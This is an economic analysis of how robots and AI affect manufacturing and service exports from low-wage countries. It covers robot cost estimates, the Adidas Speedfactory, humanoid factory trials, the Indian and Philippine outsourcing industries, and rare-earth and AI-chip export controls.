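The price of a robot arm is only part of its cost. A factory also pays for integration, which means the grippers, sensors, safety fences and programming that fit the arm to a job. Faber cites an estimate that integration adds 40% to 150% to the purchase price. Roughly,

Cost per hour = (price × (1 + integration share) / years of use + yearly maintenance) / hours worked + electricity

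The table is based on a hypothetical robot arm that costs $50,000, lasts eight years and needs $5,000 of maintenance a year and 15 cents of electricity an hour. Each daily shift adds 2,000 scheduled hours a year, and the arm is out of order for 10% of them. The table excludes interest.

| Shifts a day | Integration adds 40% | Integration adds 150% |
|---|---|---|
| One | $7.80 an hour | $11.60 an hour |
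| Two | $4.00 | $5.90 |
| Three | $2.70 | $4.00 |

A factory worker costs very roughly $45 an hour in the United States, including benefits, $7 in China, $3 in Vietnam and $1 in Bangladesh. If the arm does one person's work at the same speed, it costs far less than an American worker in every case. In China it saves money with two shifts but not with one. In Vietnam it saves money only with three shifts and cheap integration, and in Bangladesh it never does. Even with three shifts, maintenance and electricity alone come to about $1.08 an hour, so a Bangladeshi factory would lose money on an arm that was free to buy and integrate.

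Product changes can reverse these results. If engineers had to repeat half of a $75,000 integration job every year, the robot's cost on two shifts would rise from $5.90 to about $16 an hour, more than twice the Chinese wage. Breakdowns can be as expensive. If a stopped robot also idled 20 American workers, 40 hours of stoppages a year, or 1% of the schedule, would add $10 to the robot's hourly cost.

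Integration may also cost more in poor countries, because specialists are scarcer there. Faber suggests this is one reason American firms install robots at home and not in Mexico.

The same job can therefore be worth automating in one country and not in another. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge which of 18,797 work tasks firms could feasibly automate with current technology in each of 124 economies. The share ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43% of tasks were feasible to automate under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7% in high-income countries. The tasks come from every kind of job, including office work. The labels are a model's judgements, but they improved predictions of which technologies firms use, and the scores for physical factory work were higher in countries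 with more robots.

### The Adidas Speedfactory

Adidas tried to work around the difficulty of soft materials by changing how it made the shoe. At its Speedfactory plant in Ansbach, Germany, machines moulded and bonded most of what workers elsewhere stitch and glue, according to Bloomberg's *Adidas Abandons Robotic Factory Experiment in U.S., Europe*. The plant began production in 2016, and a second opened near Atlanta in 2017. Adidas expected each to reach half a million pairs a year and planned more plants in western Europe, Fortune (2016) reported. It wanted to bring new styles to its main markets faster and avoid rising Asian wages and shipping costs, according to The Express Tribune.

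Adidas's Ansbach plant could make 1,500 pairs a day, or about 500,000 a year, with some 160 workers. Bloomberg gives these figures for Ansbach alone, though some accounts give them for both plants together. BSS's *Adidas shifts German, US smart factories to Asia* puts the two plants' output at a million pairs, out of roughly 400 million that Adidas made each year. Ansbach could finish a running shoe in a day, while the same shoe took two or three months in China and Vietnam because its parts travelled between specialised suppliers.

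In November 2019 Adidas announced that its Speedfactories in Germany and the US would stop production by April 2020 and that two Asian suppliers would adopt their methods. The suppliers' factories are in Vietnam and China, according to The Robot Report. Adidas said it expected to make better use of existing capacity and produce a wider range of shoes (adidas, 2019). Martin Shankland, a board member, called the arrangement "more flexible and economic". A spokesperson told Quartz that the know-how and the suppliers were in Asia, where Adidas already made more than 90% of its products (*Adidas is shutting down its Speedfactories in Germany and the US*).

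The Ansbach plant could make knitted running shoes with one type of sole. It could not make leather shoes with rubber soles, such as the Stan Smith, because their parts had to be joined in a different way, which Adidas had not automated. Being close to customers was meant to help the plant keep up with fashion, but a new type of shoe might have needed new machines.

Adidas never published the plants' costs, so outsiders can't check how large a part wages played. A rough estimate suggests they still mattered. If each of the 160 workers cost $70,000 a year, labour came to about $22 a pair. At $3 an hour, the same money would buy more than seven hours of work in a Vietnamese factory, probably far more than a running shoe needs. The machines had removed a lot of labour, but apparently not enough to make up for German wages. The machines were also easy to move, so Asia's supplier network could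 draw the automated process there, as those who expect production to stay in China would predict.

### AI models that control robots

Adidas built the Speedfactory before AI models could control robots. A vision-language-action model turns spoken or written instructions and camera images directly into movement (Faisal, 2026, *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries*). If such models worked well enough, a factory could tell or show a robot what to do, and most of the programming cost would disappear.

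The American company Figure tested how well its model copes with new surroundings by sending humanoid robots into 30 homes they had never been in. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. They succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). The gain came from data, and companies can collect more of it, but a factory line needs a success rate of around 99.9%. Factory robots already do much better than 56% because factories are more orderly than homes and a robot can train for one particular job, but robots specialised in this way lose the ability to switch jobs.

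Companies are now collecting that data on a large scale. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of its Optimus humanoids and have them practise tasks. In the Chinese manufacturing city of Cixi, a training centre opened in May with 40 robots and mock-ups of work in nine local industries.

### Humanoid robots in factories

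Most humanoids in factories are still on trial. The table lists cases from 2026, with the companies' own performance figures.

| Robot and place | Task | Performance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, at BMW in South Carolina | Moves parts from containers to trolleys | Slower than people | Trial |
| Aitu, at Chinese clothing makers | Separates and aligns pieces of fabric | 97% success at separating one type of fabric | Production trials |
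| PIABOT G2, at a Chinese electronics maker | Not specified | 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error | Trial |
| PIABOT G2, on a seat-belt parts line | Cuts screw threads in aluminium parts | As little as 12.9 seconds, against about 18 for a worker | One job on a factory line |
| Apptronik, at Mercedes | Sorts and handles parts | None given | Trial |

The BMW and Mercedes cases come from Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026), and the Chinese cases come from Xinhua. *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (Boeriu, 2026) describes Figure's newest model as taking over the parts-sorting job, but two months later a BMW logistics manager said the robots were still slower than people.

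An error-free shift is impressive, but it is a short test. Even if the G2's true error rate were 1 in 760, it would have about a 5% chance of completing 2,283 tasks without a mistake. With that error rate at each of 50 stations, about one product in 16 would encounter at least one error. Months of error-free shifts would be much stronger evidence.

Aitu's robots show how much speed matters. In June the company's chief executive said they were 20% to 30% as efficient as a person, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成* (2026), a Chinese news report. At a trade fair, one took ten seconds to put a piece of cloth on the table. In July Aitu estimated that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months. At a quarter of human speed and a wage of $7 an hour, a robot running around the clock would save at most about $23,000 in wages in that time. Aitu must therefore expect a very low price, have made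 the robots faster since June, or count savings other than wages.

Humanoids built for factories can cost far more than that. The Chinese company UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for about 820 million yuan, services included, or roughly $113,000 each, according to China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). If one lasts five years, works two shifts and has yearly maintenance costs of a tenth of its price, it costs about $9.50 an hour. At full human speed, it would easily undercut an American worker but not a Chinese one. At a quarter of that speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost $38, close to the American wage.

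Five years may be a generous estimate of a humanoid robot's working life. Elon Musk told investors in October that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus did not wear out after a month of use, and that its hands and AI needed more work. Tesla has begun early production on a line designed for a million robots a year, but it does not expect to deliver any to other companies until around the end of 2027. TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) reports that UBTECH's newest model can work for eight hours. It does so by swapping batteries, which deals with charging but does not make the robot more durable.

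Sales figures are a weak measure of useful work. A research firm counted about 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 (Chi and Zhang, 2026, *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments*), less than half the 40,000 in the Chinese industry report. Some of UBTECH's orders come from centres that use the robots to collect training data. Plans are even weaker evidence. The carmaker BYD planned to use more than 20,000 of its own humanoids in its factories in 2026, and the sewing-machine maker Jack Technology ordered 2,000. 潮新闻 also found that humanoids at the carmaker Zeekr had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment after a period in the factory.

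More than 80% of UBTECH's full-size humanoid robots went to industrial uses in 2025, but Jiao Jichao, a vice president at the company, told Yicai that nobody had yet deployed fully autonomous, reliable and long-running robots at scale (*具身智能迎来落地关键期，竞争转向“拼大脑”“拼体系化能力”*, 2026). Jiao therefore saw little point in discussing prices or returns on investment.

General-purpose robots may not need to look human. General Motors is testing robotic arms with hands but no legs. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, says humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". An AI model that can handle cables could control a cheap arm bolted to a bench, and a breakthrough would then show up first in sales of ordinary industrial robots.

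### Factories that run with few workers

A few factories already run for long periods without production workers. At a site near Mount Fuji, the Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build robots since 2001, and some lines can run unattended for up to 30 days. In 2024, the Chinese company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing that it says can run 24 hours a day without people on the line. People still maintain the machines and prepare the factory for new products.

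Both companies control the design of their products as well as their factories. They can replace a cable that a robot cannot handle with a rigid connector, and they make enough units to pay for special equipment. A contract manufacturer that changes its products every season, as many clothing factories do, has neither advantage. Xiaomi's plant suggests that the 50 to 55 manual steps in phone assembly could be reduced.

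### A theory of sudden change

Fang and colleagues argue that production will spread out suddenly once robots pass certain thresholds. All three have ties to a company called LeTau Robotics, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested their model against data. It rates robots from 0 to 1 on four abilities: dexterity, adapting to new tasks, reliability, and combining touch with vision. As these improve, labour costs count for less in the choice of a site, and closeness to customers and energy count for more. Factories can also get smaller, because

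Smallest profitable batch = (fixed costs + cost of switching products) / (price − cost of one more unit)

Suppose a product sells for $100 and each extra unit costs $80 to make. With $8 million of fixed costs and $2 million for the switch, a factory must make 500,000 units to break even. If flexible robots cut these costs to $1 million and $200,000, it needs to make only 60,000. A city that buys 100,000 units a year could then have its own factory. In the model, factories that no longer need people can be built wherever there is energy, and dry, sunny places such as Denver or the Atacama Desert in Chile would suit the machines.

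For electronics, Fang and colleagues estimate that robots' dexterity would have to rise from 0.70 today to a threshold of 0.92, their ability to adapt to new tasks from 0.30 to 0.70, and their reliability from 0.99 to above 0.995. They expect this to take five to eight years, compared with 10 to 15 for aircraft and eight to 18 for food. They call the thresholds order-of-magnitude estimates, and they assume that robots' abilities only improve and that politics does not hold back their use.

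The reliability threshold is also ambiguous. The paper defines reliability as the chance that a machine gets through a shift without help, but its calculation for a 50-station line treats reliability as the chance of completing a single operation. If each station has a 99.5% chance of getting through a shift, the line needs help in about one shift in five. If each station instead has a 99.5% chance of completing a single operation, a line that starts 120 products an hour stops about 27 times an hour.

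The model also does not explain why the whole economy would change at once. The best site for one product can switch abruptly, as in the landed-cost example, where a robot cost of just under $15 a unit brings production home. But shirts, phones and car seats would reach that point at different times, so total production would probably shift gradually. A small factory also needs parts, and if these still come from Asia, being near the customer saves less. The Speedfactory was the kind of small plant near its customers that the theory predicts. Its failure shows that fast delivery alone was not enough to keep it open, but does not refute the theory, because robots were still far below the proposed thresholds when it closed.

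### Signs that robots can replace factory workers in general

Repeat orders would be better evidence than large first orders, especially from factories with no stake in the robot maker. BYD builds its own humanoids and Hyundai owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, so both have reasons to use them that a clothing factory lacks. Contracts that pay the supplier for each good part would be even better evidence, because the supplier would bear the cost of slow work and breakdowns.

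Useful performance figures would cover months of ordinary production and count everyone who helps the robots, including engineers and remote operators. If robots could match people's speed, work whole shifts without help and learn a new product in hours, integration would add perhaps 10% to a robot's price instead of 40% to 150%, and small factories that change products often would start to buy robots.

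The kind of work robots do matters as much as the number of robots. Robots that sew shirts or route cables would take over the work that has kept factories in low-wage countries, so their spread would be much stronger evidence of change than an increase in welding robots. China's clothing factories, where Aitu's robots are already being tested, should be among the first places where robots take over this work.

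Bangladesh is the hardest test of whether robots can replace low-wage factory workers. American factories can profit from expensive and rather slow robots, but a factory that pays $1 an hour would buy them only if they were cheap, reliable and quick to learn. If Bangladeshi clothing makers began replacing sewing workers with robots, without subsidies or a shortage of workers, it would mean that low wages had stopped protecting sewing jobs almost everywhere.

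## What AI is doing to services sold from low-wage countries

A factory has to buy a robot, fit it to a job and keep it running, while an office can start using an AI model over the internet the same day. AI can therefore start doing the office work that poorer countries export before robots start making the goods they export. Bangladesh, for example, may keep its sewing jobs for years, but its online freelancers already compete with AI.

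### How office work became an export

In the 1990s, cheap phone and data links let companies send office work abroad. Western firms hired Indian programmers to fix the "year 2000" date problem in old software, and many kept them on for maintenance and new projects. Raymond and Dillon (2026) note in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* that India had English-speaking engineers, strong technical universities and low wages. Indian companies also took on back-office work such as payroll and insurance claims. The Philippines specialised in call centres, helped by its people's fluent English and familiarity with American culture.

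The Indian revenue and export figures below are from *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), a release by Nasscom, the industry's association. The headcount is from Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*, and the share of GDP is from *India Tech's Next Innings* (Gupta, Gandhi and Bahal, 2026). The Philippine revenue and employment figures are from *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist JC Punongbayan. The export shares are rough calculations from official trade totals.

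| | India, year to March 2026 | Philippines, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $315 billion | $40 billion |
| Of which exports | $246 billion | nearly all |
| Share of all exports of goods and services | about 30% | about a third |
| Employees | 5.95 million | 1.9 million |
| Share of GDP | nearly 7% | about 8% |

IT services bring in $149 billion of India's total, engineering and research $63 billion, and call centres and back-office work $59 billion. In the Philippines, call centres and similar services employ 1.68 million of the 1.9 million workers.

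### Replacement or telemigration

Some predict that AI will replace remote workers and shift their income to the firms and countries that own the models. Others predict that AI will make remote workers more useful, so rich countries will send more work abroad. The best-known version of the second prediction is in the trade economist Richard Baldwin's 2019 book *The Globotics Upheaval*. Baldwin calls people who live in one country and work for an office in another "telemigrants". As machine translation and video calls improve, a firm in Ohio could hire an accountant in Lima almost as easily as one across town, and for much less.

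Baldwin expected software to take over office work too. The book quotes an automation company's estimate that a job costing $50,000 a year at home costs $20,000 offshore and $5,000 or less with software. On those figures, when a client replaces an offshore worker with software, the exporting country loses $20,000 a year, of which the client keeps at least $15,000 and the software's owner receives the rest. The estimate predates today's AI models and comes from a company that sold the software, but it shows that the owners of AI need not receive most of the income that exporters lose.

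Whether remote workers gain from AI depends on how much more work clients send them. One study found that AI helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. At that rate, a call centre would need 13% fewer people for the same work, so clients would have to send 15% more work to keep everyone employed. Some of that work could come from jobs still done in rich countries. But if AI resolved half of all queries by itself, clients would have to send twice as many queries to keep everyone employed.

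AI translation could also hurt India and the Philippines by removing the advantage that fluent English gives them over competitors with equally low wages. So far, though, AI works less well in languages with little text to learn from. Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, estimates that language lowers the share of people who use AI in countries where such languages are spoken by about 20%.

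### Freelancers lost work first

Clients can stop using a freelancer at short notice, so the effects of AI should appear early on websites where firms hire freelancers for single tasks. *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026) studies one such website from 2022 to 2024, where most clients are in rich countries and many workers are in South Asia. It uses an AI model to rate how well AI could do the tasks behind each of more than 2,700 skills, then compares demand for higher-rated and lower-rated skills before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

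For a skill with average exposure, the number of contracts going to developing countries fell by 34% and their value by 43%. (One slide puts the fall in value at 53%, which seems to be in log points and converts to about 41%.) Betai and Chen found no such effect in developed countries. Workers who stayed on the website got 37% fewer jobs, but each job paid 41% more, so their earnings did not clearly change. The top 1% of workers increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points.

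These estimates measure the fall relative to a hypothetical skill that AI cannot perform at all. If clients spent some of their savings on skills that AI performs badly, the total loss to developing countries would be smaller.

Bangladeshi freelancers whom Hasan (2026) interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* said that prices also fell. Of the 30 interviewed, 21 used AI in their work and 16 said it was replacing freelance jobs. As tasks became faster, clients offered less for them, sometimes citing AI. Each freelancer had a reason to use AI to keep up, but when they all did, the price of their work fell. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

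### Slow growth at the large Indian firms

India's large IT companies work under contracts that often last for years, and their figures have changed much less. The table shows revenue growth over the previous quarter, excluding exchange-rate effects, from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026), and changes in headcount from Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026).

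| July to September 2026 | Revenue | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| HCLTech | +2.3% | rose |
| Infosys | +1.2% | +4,480 |
| TCS | +0.5% | +4,258 |
| Wipro | 0% | fell |

The five largest firms, which include Tech Mahindra, added 16,055 people between April and September, or about 1% of their workforce. They added only 3,097 in the same months of 2025, when TCS was laying off nearly 20,000 people. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, told Business Standard that headcount was still growing roughly in line with revenue. If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, revenue should be growing much faster than headcount.

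But the industry is changing the kind of worker it hires. A recruiter told the newspaper that layoffs exceeded replacement hiring among people with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support, where AI reduces routine work. Hiring for AI, cloud and cybersecurity roles was growing by about 16% a year, while overall IT hiring had fallen by 3%.

The firms do not publish an average contract price, so the evidence on prices is indirect. ANI's *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics* (2026) attributes slow growth to the conflict in the Middle East and to clients demanding lower prices because of AI. Profit margins have held steady, at 24% for TCS and 21% for Infosys, according to *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Margins can hold steady while prices fall. If a firm cuts the price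 of a $100 job to $90 and AI lowers its costs from $76 to $68.40, its margin is still 24%. The client saves $10, and the firm needs more work to keep its revenue from shrinking.

AI also brings in new work. EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as 'Anti-AI' Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026) reports that AI work accounted for 10.5% of Infosys's quarterly revenue. At TCS, it brings in $3.1 billion a year, also about a tenth of revenue, though the two companies measure it differently. TCS's total revenue grew only 2.4% from a year earlier, so AI work may have partly replaced older work.

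### More revenue and fewer new jobs in the Philippines

Employment in the Philippine call-centre industry grew by 3.7% in 2025, even though the industry was expected to be among the first that AI would hurt. Its association once aimed for 2.5 million jobs by 2028 and now expects 2.14 million at most. Punongbayan sees the cut as partly a correction of an unrealistic target, which would have required growth of almost 10% a year.

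The association expects revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion in 2028, according to *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026). If revenue and employment both reached the top of their forecast ranges, revenue would grow by 26% in three years and employment by 13%. Revenue per worker would rise by about 4% a year, partly because of inflation. Revenue per worker in India rose by a similar amount in the year to March 2026. Both countries could therefore keep increasing their export income while creating fewer jobs for each extra dollar.

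These totals cannot show how many people the industry would have hired without AI. American politicians have also proposed laws and rules to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad, and these proposals could make clients postpone expansion even if AI had no effect.

### Separating AI from weak demand

Technology companies had reasons to hire less after 2022 that had nothing to do with AI, including higher interest rates and too much hiring during the pandemic. Raymond and Dillon found a way to separate these causes by studying GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that helps programmers write code, at 5,414 multinational firms. (Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

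Large firms usually need their legal, security and purchasing teams to approve new software. These teams already meet for scheduled reviews of the firm's GitHub contract, so firms with an early review tended to adopt Copilot earlier. GitHub had set the schedule before Copilot existed, so a firm's hiring plans are unlikely to have determined its review date. If hiring falls first at firms with early reviews, Copilot is the likely cause.

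One year after adoption, firms that adopted Copilot because of their review were hiring 29% fewer technical workers per quarter, but they were not laying off more workers. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not clearly fall. Across all the firms, technical hiring fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024. Copilot explains between 10% and 51% of that decline, depending on how many adopters responded in the same way, so roughly half or more of it had other causes.

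Raymond and Dillon also looked for a shift of hiring to India and found none. Four quarters after a review, hiring had fallen by about 6% in India and 3% in the firms' home countries. But the margin of error for India runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 36%, so the result rules out neither prediction. The study covers only the multinationals' own staff in India, not the work they buy from companies such as TCS.

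The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly suggested code and answered questions. Newer AI agents can carry out long programming jobs by themselves, which could reduce hiring of experienced engineers as well.

### Exposure in 135 countries

*Disruption without Dividend?*, a joint paper by the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), estimates how many jobs generative AI could affect. It uses scores for nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations. Workers and experts judged how far AI could automate a sample of the tasks, and an AI model extended their judgements to the rest. Occupations in which most tasks score high count as at risk of automation. Those with more mixed or lower scores count as open to augmentation, meaning AI would help with some tasks and leave the others to people. The paper then counts how many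 people in each country work in each occupation.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exposed jobs in high-income countries | about 32% |
| Exposed jobs in low-income countries | about 15% |
| Jobs open to augmentation, worldwide | about 17% |
| Jobs at risk of automation, worldwide | about 8% |
| Jobs open to augmentation in 49 countries with internet data | 441.8 million |
| Of these, held by people without internet access | 66.9 million |

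In poor countries, most people whose jobs AI could automate are already online, while many of those it could help are not. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore expect the losses to arrive faster than the gains. They warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which poor countries never develop the office jobs that once helped women and young people into good work elsewhere. But they find that people with the same job title do less analytical work in poorer countries, so standard measures probably overstate AI's effect there.

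National averages are a poor guide to how exposed a country's exports are to AI. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) puts office and knowledge work at 61% of jobs in the United States and only 14% in India, which makes India look sheltered. But India's technology industry employs about 1% of the country's workers and earns about 30% of its export income. An Indian programmer who works for an American bank may also do much the same tasks as an American one, in which case the adjustment for less analytical work does not apply.

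### If AI can run a service from start to finish

As with factory work, low wages would stop attracting office work if AI could do all of it more cheaply. Baldwin expects the surviving jobs to be those that require people to be in the same room, such as nursing or teaching small children. A country cannot sell that work over the internet. Remote workers might still take responsibility for what AI does, or calm angry customers who insist on talking to a person, but such work may not support millions of jobs.

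### Which states lose income and leverage

If India lost a fifth of its technology exports, it would lose about $49 billion a year, or 1.2% of its GDP. The same percentage loss in the Philippines would be $8 billion, or 1.6% of GDP. Both countries use this income to pay for imports such as oil. They would also lose some leverage. A bank that relies on staff in Bengaluru to maintain its systems cannot replace those workers quickly, but it could do so more easily if AI could do this work.

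Countries that depend on money sent home by migrants face a related risk. These remittances, mostly from Russia, equal 37% of Tajikistan's GDP, so Murugan and colleagues count the country as more exposed than they would based on its domestic jobs alone. But they use Russia's overall exposure, and many Tajik migrants work in construction, which AI affects less.

Exporters that adopt AI come to depend on whoever supplies it. An Indian firm that uses an American model to serve American clients depends on the United States for both its sales and one of its main tools. Microsoft cut off an Indian customer in July 2025, when it suspended services to Nayara Energy, an oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026), by the Indian government's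 think tank NITI Aayog, treats the technology services industry's response to AI as a matter of India's strategic position as well as its economy.

### What open-weight models change

Suppose an Indian firm used to do a job for $100, nearly all of which stayed in India. With AI, the client pays only $80, and $8 of that goes to an American AI company. India keeps $72 and needs 39% more such jobs to earn as much as before. If the firm instead spent $3 on rented chips to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, India would keep $77 and need 30% more jobs. Most of the loss comes from the lower price, which an open-weight model does not reverse. Open-weight models might even push the price down further, because clients can download them too and do the work themselves.

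Open-weight models do more to reduce dependence, because a developer cannot switch off a copy that a firm has downloaded and runs on its own computers. But the developer can stop releasing new versions, and the firm still needs chips, which few countries make. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and some American clients may not want those models to process their data.

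An exporter could use a foreign company's model and keep an open-weight one as a backup. If the foreign company cut off access, the exporter's work might get worse, but it could keep serving its clients. The backup would not help if the clients' own government stopped them from buying services abroad.

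## Whether control of scarce inputs gives lasting leverage

A carmaker that loses its supply of rare-earth magnets may need years to find another, while a firm can download a backup AI model in an afternoon. China has restricted exports of rare earths several times since 2010, and the United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since 2022. These restrictions give some idea of what a state can gain by withholding an input and how quickly its customers learn to manage without it.

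### Japan in 2010

On 7 September 2010, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near islands that both countries claim. Japan arrested the captain, and China demanded his release. Global Trade Alert, which keeps a database of trade measures, records a halt in Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan from 21 September to 20 November. Japan freed the captain on 24 September.

A three-day halt in shipments could hardly have stopped a factory, so if it worked, it did so through fear of a longer one. China had also suspended high-level talks and detained four Japanese employees of a construction company. The Chinese government denied ordering a ban, and *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* questions whether there was one. China had already cut its export quota for all countries by about 40% that summer. Japan released the captain but kept control of the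 islands.

Seaman (2012) calculated from customs data that Japan bought 82% of its rare earths directly from China in 2010, and a smaller share two years later. Japan also imported less in total, partly because some makers of high-end glass replaced a rare-earth polishing powder with other materials. A Japanese state agency and the trading house Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports has been around 60% in recent years.

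Gholz and Hughes, in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, found that many adjustments kept the cost to Japan low when China restricted rare earth exports in 2010. China supplied nearly all the world's rare earths at the time, so this should have been close to a best case for economic sanctions. Harald Fadinger and co-authors, in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found that China's restrictions also led to innovation in foreign industries that use rare earths. They argue that this response can be strong enough to leave those industries better off than before.

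But Japan only partly escaped its dependence on China. Prices of some rare earths rose more than tenfold between early 2010 and mid-2011, then lost most of that gain by 2013. Molycorp, which had reopened an American mine while prices were high, went bankrupt in 2015. Almost all refining of dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong in hot motors, stayed in China. Lynas began producing them commercially only in 2025.

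### The magnet licences of April 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. The rule covered buyers in every country. China cited national security, but the timing suggests that it wanted lower tariffs.

Officials issued licences slowly, and China's magnet exports fell to about 1,200 tonnes in May, 74% less than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week, Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan, and several European parts makers shut production lines. In India, Bajaj Auto roughly halved its output of electric scooters in July.

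Within a month, the European price of dysprosium had tripled to about $850 a kilogram, and terbium had risen from about $965 to $3,000. But the shortage did more harm than the higher prices. If a car's magnets contain 50 grams of dysprosium, the increase added less than $30 to the cost of the car, which carmakers would gladly have paid to keep their plants open.

In May, the two governments agreed to cut the tariffs they had added that year, from 145% to 30% on the American side and from 125% to 10% on the Chinese side. Magnets were only one reason, because the tariffs were also stopping much of the trade between the two countries. When China remained slow to approve licences, the United States blocked exports of jet-engine parts, chip-design software and ethane to China. It lifted those blocks after a June deal in which China promised to approve licences faster. In July it also let Nvidia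 resume sales to China of the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet American export rules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked that decision to the magnet deal, which makes it the clearest concession China obtained.

China's magnet exports were back to about 5,600 tonnes in July, but its customers had begun to prepare for another shortage. The US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine. It also guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in magnets. That was almost twice the market price. MP Materials plans to be able to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year from 2028, about a sixth of what China exported in 2024.

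### Wider controls, then a series of short truces

In October 2025 China announced its broadest controls yet. They added five more rare earths and, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), for the first time covered products that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths. American semiconductor rules already applied to foreign-made goods in this way. Ten days before China's announcement, the United States had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. Trump responded to the Chinese controls by threatening a further 100% tariff.

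At a summit in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, both sides backed down. China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over the drug fentanyl. China therefore gained a modest tariff cut and relief from a month-old rule, but the main American chip controls stayed in place.

On 9 November 2026, one day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by only two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the extension as part of negotiations over a more lasting trade deal. On 24 November China also extended the suspension of its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms makers use, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on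 strategic metals* (2026) reports. China had imposed the ban in December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls.

| Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | In force |
| Five more rare earths, foreign-made products, some processing technology and battery materials (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
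| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on civilian-military goods for American military users (December 2024) | In force |

The licence requirements that stopped car plants in 2025 are still in force, and China can use them without announcing anything new. According to Evenett's *Divide and Rule?* (2026), magnet exports in the six months after Busan were the highest in at least four years, but China divided them unevenly among its main trading partners. Licensing lets a government supply one country and keep another short, which makes it harder for customers to act together. However, some of the exports probably went into stockpiles, which would weaken the next threat.

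Japan is again among the countries under pressure. In *China and Japan aren't talking. Will their rare earth trade go quiet?*, Wong and Jennings describe limited Chinese controls on critical minerals and Japanese fears of a broader ban. Those fears suggest that Japan remains dependent on China despite the lesson of 2010.

### American controls on AI chips

China imposed its rare-earth controls during disputes that a concession could settle. The American chip controls of October 2022 were instead meant to keep China from obtaining the computing power for advanced military and AI systems, and the United States named no concession that would end them. Since 2025, though, it has also used them in trade talks, and has both tightened and loosened the rules.

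| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the best AI chips and for equipment to make advanced chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Rules also cover the slower chips that Nvidia designed for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Rules add high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 | Tighter |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales resume, with 15% of the revenue for the US government | Looser |
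| December 2025 and January 2026 | US permits sales of the far stronger H200 case by case, for a 25% share | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Tighter |

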